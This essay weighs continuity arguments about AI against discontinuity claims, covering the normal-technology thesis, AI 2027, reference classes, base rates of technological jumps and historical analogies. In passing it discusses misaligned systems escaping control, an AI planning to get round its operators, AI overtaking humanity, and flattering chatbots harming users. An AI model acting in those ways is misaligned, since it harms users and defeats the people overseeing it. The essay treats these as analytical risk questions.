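# Is AI just another technology? How to judge arguments from past technologies

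## What do people mean when they say AI is just another technology?

People often respond to warnings about advanced artificial intelligence by saying that AI is a technology like earlier ones and will only enlarge existing problems. This is a *continuity argument*, an argument that AI's effects, risks or remedies will resemble those of earlier technologies or institutions because AI is like them in relevant ways. The opposing *discontinuity claim* is that AI differs from earlier cases in a way that makes them a poor guide. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) traces the most urgent disagreements about AI policy to the disagreement between these two positions.

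On 9 October 2026 the columnist Ezra Klein interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a leading defender of the view that AI is continuous with past technologies. In the published description of the interview, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Klein asks whether AI is a kind of "alien mind", a new species that will change society so completely that comparisons with past technologies fail, or whether it is "more normal than that". Klein says Narayanan thinks people have seen something like AI before, or something close enough "that we have a road map to deal with it".

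The interview took place amid alarm about AI that autumn. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, names two triggers: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

Klein's summary starts with what AI resembles and ends with what to do about it. That is a long way to travel in one sentence. People who call AI "just another technology" may mean any of four things, and they seldom specify which:

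- AI's harms have familiar causes, such as greed, haste, rivalry and bad incentives.
- The harms will be of a familiar size, serious perhaps, but within the range that societies have survived before.
- They will arrive at a familiar pace, slowly enough for people to notice and respond.
- Familiar remedies will work, among them law, liability, inspection and ordinary security practice.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Looking at who profited may be enough to show that greed is behind a harm. A claim about size requires both a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to form an expectation about a new one, and a *base rate*, how often an outcome occurred in that class. Someone who compares AI to household appliances will expect less upheaval than someone who compares it to the steam engine. Pace matters because of the *response lag*, the time between the appearance of a harm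 and an effective correction by people or institutions. A harm that doubles every year will grow 32-fold if the correction takes five years, but only twofold if it takes one.

Fraud shows how one of these claims can be true when another is false. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor describe a criminal who tries to break into a company by phishing, which means tricking an employee with a fake message. The attacker scans social media for people who have posted personal details, writes each of them a tailored email and uses the passwords that come back. No single step is malicious in itself, and a language model cannot distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse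 should not be the main defence. They would rely on the tools that defenders have developed over decades against human attackers: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that restrict access, and staff training.

A reader can agree that the cause here is old-fashioned greed and still doubt the remedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a swindler used to write twenty tailored emails a day and a program now writes twenty thousand. The habit of distrusting clumsy, generic messages will help staff less, and a bank's fraud team hired for the old volume cannot phone every customer. The outcome depends on whether the filters improve as fast as the emails do, and the fact that greed is old is no evidence about that. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, since they want the old defences "adapted and strengthened", which is a more modest position than saying the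 old defences are enough.

People can also disagree because a harm has an unfamiliar cause but familiar remedies. *Misalignment*, a system pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend, would be a fairly unfamiliar cause of harm. Yet a company might contain a misaligned system with controls that engineers already use, such as limiting its access to what the task requires, auditing it regularly, and adding a circuit breaker that stops everything when a reading passes a set limit. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety follows this reasoning.

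### The normal technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor make one of the most developed versions of the continuity argument. Their *normal technology thesis* is that AI's effects come through slow deployment, which people and institutions can shape and control. They offer it as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool, and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that those effects, however large, will take decades, and that people and organisations will still be in charge of systems far more advanced than today's, though they present this only as the median outcome and put no probabilities on it. They recommend keeping control by fairly ordinary means, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs,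 and making society resilient enough to absorb unforeseen shocks. Drastic measures against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would in their view make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They expect people to remain in control of AI partly because people will do what it takes to remain in control. This makes the thesis awkward to test, because a defender can answer a bad outcome by saying that nobody took the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor did, however, make a few predictions specific enough to check, about election forecasting and persuasion.

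The guide, which they wrote in September 2025 to clear up misreadings, also summarises the core of the thesis, which is that there is a "long causal chain" between an increase in AI's capabilities and any effect on society. Somebody invents a method, a company builds a product on it, and early users try the product. Then, much more slowly, people change their habits and organisations change their rules. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage: large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, individuals who make simple apps with it are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation is the later adaptation.

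*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use, as distinct from its invention or release. Narayanan and Kapoor base their expectations about it on cases like electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from them until they had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. People fiercely dispute whether AI is spreading at anything like that pace. If it is, the policy advice follows naturally. Benefits and harms appear when somebody deploys a system, so people can influence them at every step between invention and use, and need not "fret as much" about how quickly laboratories make progress.

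The remaining part of the thesis concerns power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They think debates about "intelligence" have obscured it. Discussing the essay on a *New York Times* podcast, Narayanan called power "a property both of the AI system and the environment" and added that people control the environment (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). A model might propose a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still take years, because improving the model's design would not make patients fall ill or recover any sooner.

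The usual fear is that more capable systems will gain more power, and that more powerful systems will escape control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about stopping capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor's view leads them instead to try to keep AI systems from accumulating power in the first place.

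Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". The words "and should be" matter because some of these limits depend on people choosing to keep them. The length of an illness is a fact of biology, but a rule that a person must approve a payment lasts only as long as somebody enforces it, and a rival firm may gain by dropping it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want AI to carry out ever larger tasks from end to end, and they count on the resulting risks to act as a natural check. That seems right for failures that are small, frequent and easy to trace, but it is much less reassuring about a failure that is very large the first time it happens.

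In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) ask how to make drug testing faster so that patients benefit from AI's discoveries. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, as well as the "technological determinists" who expect superintelligence to sweep all obstacles away. They rely on bottlenecks to keep change gradual, but they also hope to remove some of them. These positions are consistent, but they require someone to tell useful safeguards from useless delays, which is hard.

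### What "normal" does and does not mean

The word "normal" has caused a good deal of confusion. The essay's second sentence counts both electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that the term does not equate AI with a hammer or a toothbrush, and compared AI's scale to that of the industrial revolution.

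Normal technologies have also done plenty of damage. Thompson concludes from the historical record that new technologies normally bring financial bubbles and monopolies, destroy some jobs while creating others, go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators catch up, and set off arms races between attackers and defenders. The examples include American meatpacking and coal mining. Calling AI normal may therefore not be reassuring, given how dangerous work in both industries was before they were regulated.

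Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" without claiming that its effects are predictable. They hold that a powerful technology's effects depend on how people interact with it, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. Their 2025 guide cites two effects that surprised most observers, companion chatbots and "AI psychosis", the mental harm that some users suffered with flattering chatbots, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised. They concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

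The thesis therefore differs from the cruder claim that AI merely scales up human problems. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to that claim when they discuss inequality or surveillance, where people use AI for their own ends and it amplifies a society's existing weaknesses. But they also treat accidents and misalignment as risks that need engineering, and their optimism depends on a mechanism that could in principle fail, the slow chain from capability to impact. The cruder claim offers no mechanism, so its defender has to assume that a larger version of an old problem is still manageable. The phishing case suggests that scale can overwhelm a remedy.

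The thesis is just as far from the view that AI is mostly hype. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI and that many key innovations are still missing. The journalist Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalyptic talk is a marketing scheme for seizing resources and consolidating power. Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, attacks Narayanan and Kapoor directly. Their previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*. Watters thinks AI still does not work as advertised and wonders how snake oil became normal. Watters also objects that, however well AI works, calling a technology normal presents it as the next step of "progress", which draws attention away from the companies and governments that chose it.

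Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and Narayanan told the Seoul audience that in software engineering and AI research they were advancing "very rapidly". Such advances are evidence against the view that AI does not work, but they do not weaken the normal technology thesis. That thesis is about what happens after AI leaves the laboratory, so evidence for or against it has to come mainly from deployment. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and interest in their essay surged, Narayanan and Kapoor called the reaction "strange", and added that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone doubt them either.

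### The opponents

The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean that appeared two weeks before the normal technology essay. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* sums up their fear as a superhuman AI that may soon discard humanity or turn people into "mindless pets". Their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, traces the main disagreement to *recursive self-improvement*, which is AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Thompson draws the same contrast with cars, which changed the world too but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The AI Futures Project expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that every estimate of what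 AI cannot do becomes moot. Thompson reports a similar forecast from Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who gives a 60 percent chance that AI will cross the threshold by 2028.

Asking which category AI belongs in does not help much here. *AI and the Economy* (2026) gives three marks of what economists call general-purpose technologies: use across many industries, continuous improvement, and strong complementarities with other innovations. AI has all three. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) places AI beside the steam engine and the printing press, but argues that AI breaks with them because no previous technology could autonomously accelerate its own development. Someone can accept the whole analogy with electricity and still think this difference outweighs it.

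Alexander was surprised that the original essay said so little about self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design cannot remove them. The two sides therefore disagree about more than timing. *AI 2027* argues that a sufficiently capable system would find ways past obstacles that look insurmountable to us, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that intelligence cannot overcome many of them.

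Narayanan's public position has since moved a little. In the 2025 guide, the thesis applied "even in the face of" self-improvement, though according to a footnote it was more likely to be wrong if such improvement came about. By the July 2026 keynote, the exception was part of the main claim: the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as through recursive self-improvement. In an undated note on Substack, Narayanan still expects no sudden break when AI can perform every well-specified research task, because people will be doing the work in between. But Narayanan says human control "can break" in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without people, and suggests regulating it. Narayanan thus concedes to the other side that such a loop would be abnormal, but not that it is near.

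Opponents also point to two properties that a system could have without improving itself. *Autonomy* is the degree to which a system takes consequential steps without a person deciding each one. *Goal-directedness* is a system's tendency to choose actions for their effect on an outcome and to change course when blocked. Electricity has neither property, but corporations arguably have a good deal of both, so some people who argue from precedent prefer to compare AI with corporations.

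## When is the past a good guide to a new technology?

A person who compares AI with electricity will expect decades of slow adjustment, while a person who compares it with corporations will expect powerful organisations that the law struggles to restrain. Both are arguing from the past, and their arguments have the same three steps:

1. Earlier technologies or institutions had a certain outcome. For example, they spread slowly, and people corrected the worst harms in time.
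2. AI resembles them in whatever respects produced that outcome.
3. AI will therefore probably have the same outcome.

Historians can check the first step. Most of the disagreement is about the second, which people defend in two ways. In the *inductive form*, they count cases and argue that since very few of the many technologies that frightened people led to catastrophe, this one probably won't either. In the *causal form*, they name the mechanism that limited earlier technologies and argue that it still operates.

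The slow payoff from steam can support either an inductive or a causal argument. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found, according to the IMF (2025), that the gains from steam came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented an improved engine. Somebody arguing inductively notes similar delays with electricity and computers and expects another with AI. Somebody arguing causally asks why the delays occurred. The IMF gives two reasons for the delay with steam. Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to affect the total much, and the full benefits came only after people had reorganised their work by moving into factories. Electricity later required new production lines, and computers required new ways of running an office. If firms must also reorganise to benefit from AI, the delay will recur, and the number of past examples hardly matters.

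Narayanan and Kapoor mention many precedents, but they insist that the core of their thesis is a causal understanding of how technology affects society. They write that anyone who shares that understanding already accepts the thesis.

An inductive argument fails if the new case does not belong with the old ones, however many of those there are. A causal argument can fail even when the history is accurate, because the mechanism has stopped working or somebody has found a way round it. For example, past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to rearrange their jobs around them. The AI Futures Project replies that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that people can fit it into their existing work with almost no effort, much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and adds that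 this mostly bypassed institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Those figures are old, and the two surveys probably measured different things. This is still the right way to dispute a causal argument, because both sides are checking whether the mechanism still works.

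### Which past cases count?

Anyone who uses past cases to estimate a probability must first decide which cases to count. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every event belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome differs between them. For example, a driver may be young, live in a city and own a heavy car, and each of those groups has its own accident rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability in terms of frequency, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrowing a class leaves fewer cases to count, and there is usually more than one way to narrow it. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also arises for other definitions of probability. In his view, a probability is always relative to some description of the case. The question "How likely is AI to cause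 a disaster?" is therefore incomplete until we specify what kind of thing we take AI to be.

The reference class problem, deciding which past cases to base an estimate on, is manageable for car insurers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that an insurer's estimate might vary by about 20 percent with the choice of data, which is accurate enough for insurance. Insurers also make many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small in that situation but cannot identify the right class for an individual case. The arrival of advanced AI is an individual case, so these tools cannot settle which past technologies to compare it with.

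Estimates can vary widely depending on how reference classes are combined and interpreted. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) tried different approaches to estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction before 2070, and the starting estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff still thought the exercise was worthwhile. Most of the classes did not support a chance of doom above 50 percent. The estimated chance that AI would control the resources humans now control was 5 to 60 percent, much higher than the chance of extinction.

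Reference classes owe much of their good reputation to research on planning. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo observed that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. People who do this take the *inside view* and forecast a project from its own plan. Someone taking the *outside view* ignores the project's details and forecasts from "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects".

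Kahneman told a story about this in the McKinsey Quarterly. He was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

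The outside view worked there because other teams had attempted the same task under similar conditions. In discussions of AI, people often use the term more loosely. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists what people had come to call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, and worries that the other methods benefit from its reputation. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead. An argument from a few loosely similar cases should be called an analogy, which has lower standards than a reference class for sample size and similarity.

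A useful test from discussion of the post is whether the new case differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. If it does, the argument is only an analogy. The answer depends on what one wants to forecast. Steam, electricity and the internet differ greatly as technologies that firms must learn to use, so AI may not be much of an outlier among them. But none of the three could form a plan to get round its operators, so they are very little help in forecasting whether AI will do so, even if they are excellent for forecasting productivity.

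### A reference class for diffusion but not for disaster

Narayanan and Kapoor can seem inconsistent about whether the past is a good guide to AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they assume that AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns of diffusion to apply, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. Earlier in the essay, they write that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk. A sceptic might say that they rely on history only when it is reassuring.

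I think that charge is mostly unfair.

We can count past cases of technologies spreading through economies, but there are no cases of a technology wiping out humanity. In the earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They argue that the classes other people have proposed, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that past breakthroughs and catastrophes can offer qualitative insight, and deny only that anyone can use them to derive a number that would justify a policy.

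They also describe how people can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has witnessed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts large enough to threaten civilisation. The past is a good guide there because a physical relationship connects the small impacts to the large ones. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the probability of losing control of AI from the frequency of chatbot mishaps.

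If the history of technology cannot support a high estimate of the risk from AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it cannot support a low one either, which also rules out the argument that "we have always coped before." A reader commenting under the earlier essay made a similar point, asking how they could be so sure that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They also expect people to have time to respond to AI's dangers, partly because they think deployment will be slow, and they think so partly because steam and electricity spread slowly. If they are wrong about the pace, they lose some of their grounds for optimism about safety too.

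Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the risk of nuclear war from that of catastrophic misalignment, which they call speculative because the true risk may be zero. The AI Futures Project raises another objection to this distinction, which is that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. A forecaster can start from the record of one nuclear conflict in eighty years, but that record alone isn't enough for a sensible estimate. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is harder to forecast but calls the difference one of degree, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had already said.

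The remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof, and more historical evidence will not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. The AI Futures Project answers that great uncertainty about a danger does not justify acting as if we were certain of safety.

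### How much is a run of safe cases worth?

Suppose that the reference class is sound and that every case in it turned out well. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how likely the next case is to fail. To represent complete ignorance, he treated every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. A given p would produce n safe cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each safe case makes the lower rates more likely. The probability that the next case fails is the expected failure rate, which is the integral of p(1 − p)ⁿ from 0 to 1, or 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), divided by the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ over the same range, or 1/(n + 1). This gives 1/(n + 2), a result known as *Laplace's rule of succession*.

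For someone who starts out knowing nothing about the risk, the chance that the next case fails is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent, after 20 safe cases. After 200 safe cases it is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. A perfect record over 20 technologies is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and 4.5 percent is a high chance of a catastrophe.

The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same process as the others, as Laplace knew. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. But he added that the odds were far better for anyone who understood what makes the sun rise, and this kind of understanding is the advantage of the causal form.

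A person who doubts that AI belongs with the earlier cases can put the doubt into the calculation. Let q be the probability that AI is different in a way that matters, p_new the risk if it is, and p_old the risk if it is not. The overall risk is

q × p_new + (1 − q) × p_old.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone is 90 percent sure AI is like earlier technologies, so q is 10 percent. They put the risk at 0.1 percent if they are right (p_old) and 20 percent if they are wrong (p_new). The overall risk is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0209, or about 2.1 percent. That is 21 times the risk they would have estimated by simply trusting the comparison, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility they think unlikely. More examples of safe past technologies would hardly lower the total, because it would still be 2 percent even if p_old were zero. Lowering it much further would take evidence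 about q or p_new. The case where AI is like earlier technologies contributes most of the risk only if q is below about 0.5 percent, which would require extraordinary confidence in the analogy.

Safe experience with AI itself lowers q. Suppose each trial of AI has a 20 percent chance of disaster if AI is different and a 0.1 percent chance if it is not. If ten trials pass safely, q falls from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent by Bayes' rule, and the risk at the next trial falls to about 0.3 percent. This holds only if the eleventh system is the same kind of system as the first ten. If it is much more capable, some of the original doubt returns.

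Narayanan and Kapoor would object that q and p_new are "feelings dressed up as numbers", as they say of subjective estimates in general. That is a fair objection to presenting the 2.1 percent figure to a legislature. It is a weaker objection to the structure of the calculation, because anyone who refuses to choose a value for q and relies on precedent alone has in effect set q to zero.

### How a difference of degree becomes one of kind

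More of the same is sometimes enough to change the outcome. This matters because people often defend continuity by saying that AI only does more of what earlier tools did. In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions, and the *multiplication factor* is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. After 500 generations, a thousand fissions shrink to an average of 0.04 if the factor is 0.98, so the reaction dies out, but grow to about 20 million if it is 1.02. The two factors differ by about 4 percent, and the same physics applies above and below 1.

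Suppose an observer tests factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. If they record only whether the reaction ran away, they will see three safe cases. If they instead measure the total number of fissions that each starting fission leads to, including itself, they will get 10, 20 and 50. For a factor k below 1, this total is 1/(1 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 1. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used this sort of measurement in 1942 to predict when the first reactor would sustain itself. So people can anticipate a threshold if they know it exists and measure the right quantity.

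Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the same pattern in transport. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record speed for crossing the Atlantic because none could fly that far. In 1919 two airmen flew the roughly 1,600 miles non-stop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so more than a decade of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once. Intercontinental missiles were an even clearer case, because an unpowered missile can travel that far only if it starts out extremely fast. The first one to cross an ocean was therefore bound to beat the aeroplanes by a wide margin. Grace notes that somebody watching rockets improve could have forecast the jump.

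### How often do technologies jump?

Examples like these show that jumps happen, but anyone can collect examples of either jumps or smooth progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace, Kokotajlo and two other colleagues last substantially updated in 2020, is an attempt to count both.

The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose that a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year, and is now 800. It has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if, in their judgement, it clearly broke with a well-formed trend.

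"Discontinuous Progress in History: An Update" examines 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Twelve, or 32 percent, had a large and robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these. The ten included the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor.

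AI Impacts (2019) describes its 32 percent figure as a loose upper limit. The researchers started from around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. Because they looked where they expected to find jumps, the figure is not a base rate for technology in general. The events also cluster, with four of the ten coming from three closely related measures of speed across the Atlantic. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere judged 12 of 50 technologies to be big discontinuities. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as he supposes for comparison, the share falls to 8 percent.

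How common jumps appear also depends on the unit. About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, but the same data give an average of 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, or about a 1 percent chance in a given decade. People arguing for continuity will tend to quote the 1 percent, and their opponents the 32 percent. On average, about 14 percent of a trend's total progress came in these jumps.

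A technology's fame was a poor guide to whether it brought a sudden jump in progress. The researchers found no jump in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and Eli Whitney's cotton gin was at most a moderate jump in a field that was already improving fast. Several of the large jumps were in features that hardly anyone needed. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other trends.

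This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because they care about economic and social effects, which are very different from the size of a ship. But the study is mostly about what inventors could do, and only a few of its trends measure effects on society. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds up, a jump is a sign of more fast progress to come rather than a single event followed by a return to normal.

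### Can a new technology raise only old questions?

Philosophers had a version of this argument about computers. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), James Moor argued that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. As a result, people keep gaining abilities for which they have no rules. Moor called these gaps policy vacuums. For instance, before lawmakers could decide how to protect a program, they had to decide whether it was more like an idea or a machine.

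Deborah Johnson took a more traditional view, comparing the moral problems of computing to new species of an old genus. Copying software without paying, for example, raises the old question of property in a new form, since the owner still has the original. Walter Maner replied in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996) that some problems would not exist without computers, and that failing to find a good analogy outside computing is evidence of this. One of his examples is a hospital system in Washington that stored the date as the number of days since the start of 1900, in a space that could not hold a number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the system broke down.

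That breakdown shows how badly a safe record can mislead. If the system had run without trouble for five years, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of failure on the next day at about 1 in 1,800. A programmer who knew how the system stored the date would have put the chance at close to 100 percent.

Herman Tavani, reviewing the dispute in 2002, pointed out that the two sides were partly talking about different things. A technology can have unique features without creating unique moral problems, so getting from one to the other takes a further argument. Likewise, anyone who makes a discontinuity claim about AI has to identify a new property and then show that it changes the harm or stops the remedy from working. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that because a moral question is old, we already have a rule for its new form. Johnson could be right that the question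 is old while Moor is right that nobody has such a rule.

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued against treating the law of the internet as a separate subject. Courts hear many cases about horses, including disputes over sales, races and injuries from kicks, but he thought a course on "the law of the horse" would teach students less than a course on property or contracts. He wanted lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computer networks, and he doubted that they understood the new technology well enough to write special rules for it.

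Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, argued in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach* (1999) that law is only one of four things that constrain behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and what he called architecture, meaning the way the physical world or a piece of software works. A law against selling pornography to children is fairly easy to enforce in a shop, because the shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child. On the internet of the 1990s, the operator of a website could not see who was visiting. The law and the principle behind it had not changed, but enforcement had depended on sellers being able to see their customers, a condition nobody had needed to write down.

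Easterbrook's advice is good as long as such unstated conditions still hold. The equivalent exercise for AI is to take a remedy that worked before and ask which conditions it depended on. It may have worked because the culprit was a person whom a court could punish, or because producing another expert took twenty years of education.

### Base-raters and growthers

On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen published a column, quoted at length by the AI Futures Project, about two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" looked at how fast the virus was spreading and extended the curve. "Base-raters" accepted that cases were growing exponentially but still thought the worst scenarios unlikely, "even if they cannot exactly say why". In the base-raters' favour, Cowen noted that most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time, and that base-rate thinking is often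 more reliable than the supposed wisdom of experts. He did not know which side was wiser, but leaned towards the growthers.

The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project compares the base-raters to people who set aside AI risks as too speculative, because both groups waited for proof of steps that had not yet happened. The base-raters, for example, were waiting for proof that the virus would spread as easily outside China.

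People who judged COVID-19 by past outbreaks had real precedents. The 2003 outbreak of SARS, caused by a closely related virus, ended after about 8,000 known cases. But SARS patients were usually most infectious once they were visibly ill, so health workers could find and isolate them in time. People with COVID-19 often passed it on before they felt sick, so isolating those who were visibly ill was no longer enough. Like a chain reaction, an epidemic dies out if each case leads to fewer than one other on average and grows if each leads to more. If 100 cases double every three days, there will be about 100,000 a month later.

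One alarm that proved correct does not make growthers right in general. The AI Futures Project itself brings up the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. Astronomers had detected a poisonous gas in the comet's tail, which the Earth was about to pass through, and some people bought gas masks and "comet pills". The gas was far too thin to hurt anyone, as astronomers explained at the time, so in this case the people who understood the mechanism were calm.

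The American swine flu scare of 1976 is closer to the AI debate, because the alarm came from a precedent. In February, a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. The government decided to vaccinate the whole country. It vaccinated more than 40 million people before stopping the programme in December, after reports that some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The pandemic never came, and by the time vaccinations began in October, nearly eight months had passed without a sustained outbreak beyond the base.

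## Were nuclear weapons just bigger bombs?

A precedent made experts more frightened than necessary in 1976, but thirty years earlier one had reassured several well-informed people about the atomic bomb. Allied aircraft had burned dozens of German and Japanese cities before August 1945, and Hiroshima could look like one more to someone who had walked through those ruins.

Alexander de Seversky, a Russian-born pilot and aircraft designer, had walked through many bombed cities as a consultant to the US Secretary of War. He published "Atomic Bomb Hysteria" in Reader's Digest in February 1946 and made the case at length in *Air Power* (de Seversky, 1950). He wrote that from the air, Hiroshima had the same pinkish carpet of ash and rusted metal as Yokohama or Osaka. Near the point directly under the explosion, he found concrete buildings still standing, some with their flagpoles. He concluded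 that fire in flimsy wooden houses had done most of the damage, and that 200 B-29 bombers carrying about 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of what Allied bombing had achieved, arrived at nearly the same number. It estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of incendiary, high-explosive and fragmentation bombs. Matching Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s and 1,200 tons. Both estimates assumed the light opposition of August 1945 and the average accuracy of crews in the last three months of the war. American commanders had already sent out bigger raids. One night in March 1945, about 300 B-29s burned some 16 square miles of Tokyo, compared with about four square miles at Hiroshima.

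The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, but 2,100 tons of bombs could do as much damage. This is because an explosion spreads in every direction, so its radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of its energy. A bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches ten times as far and flattens a hundred times the area. De Seversky compared using the atomic bomb to piling manure in the middle of an acre instead of spreading it.

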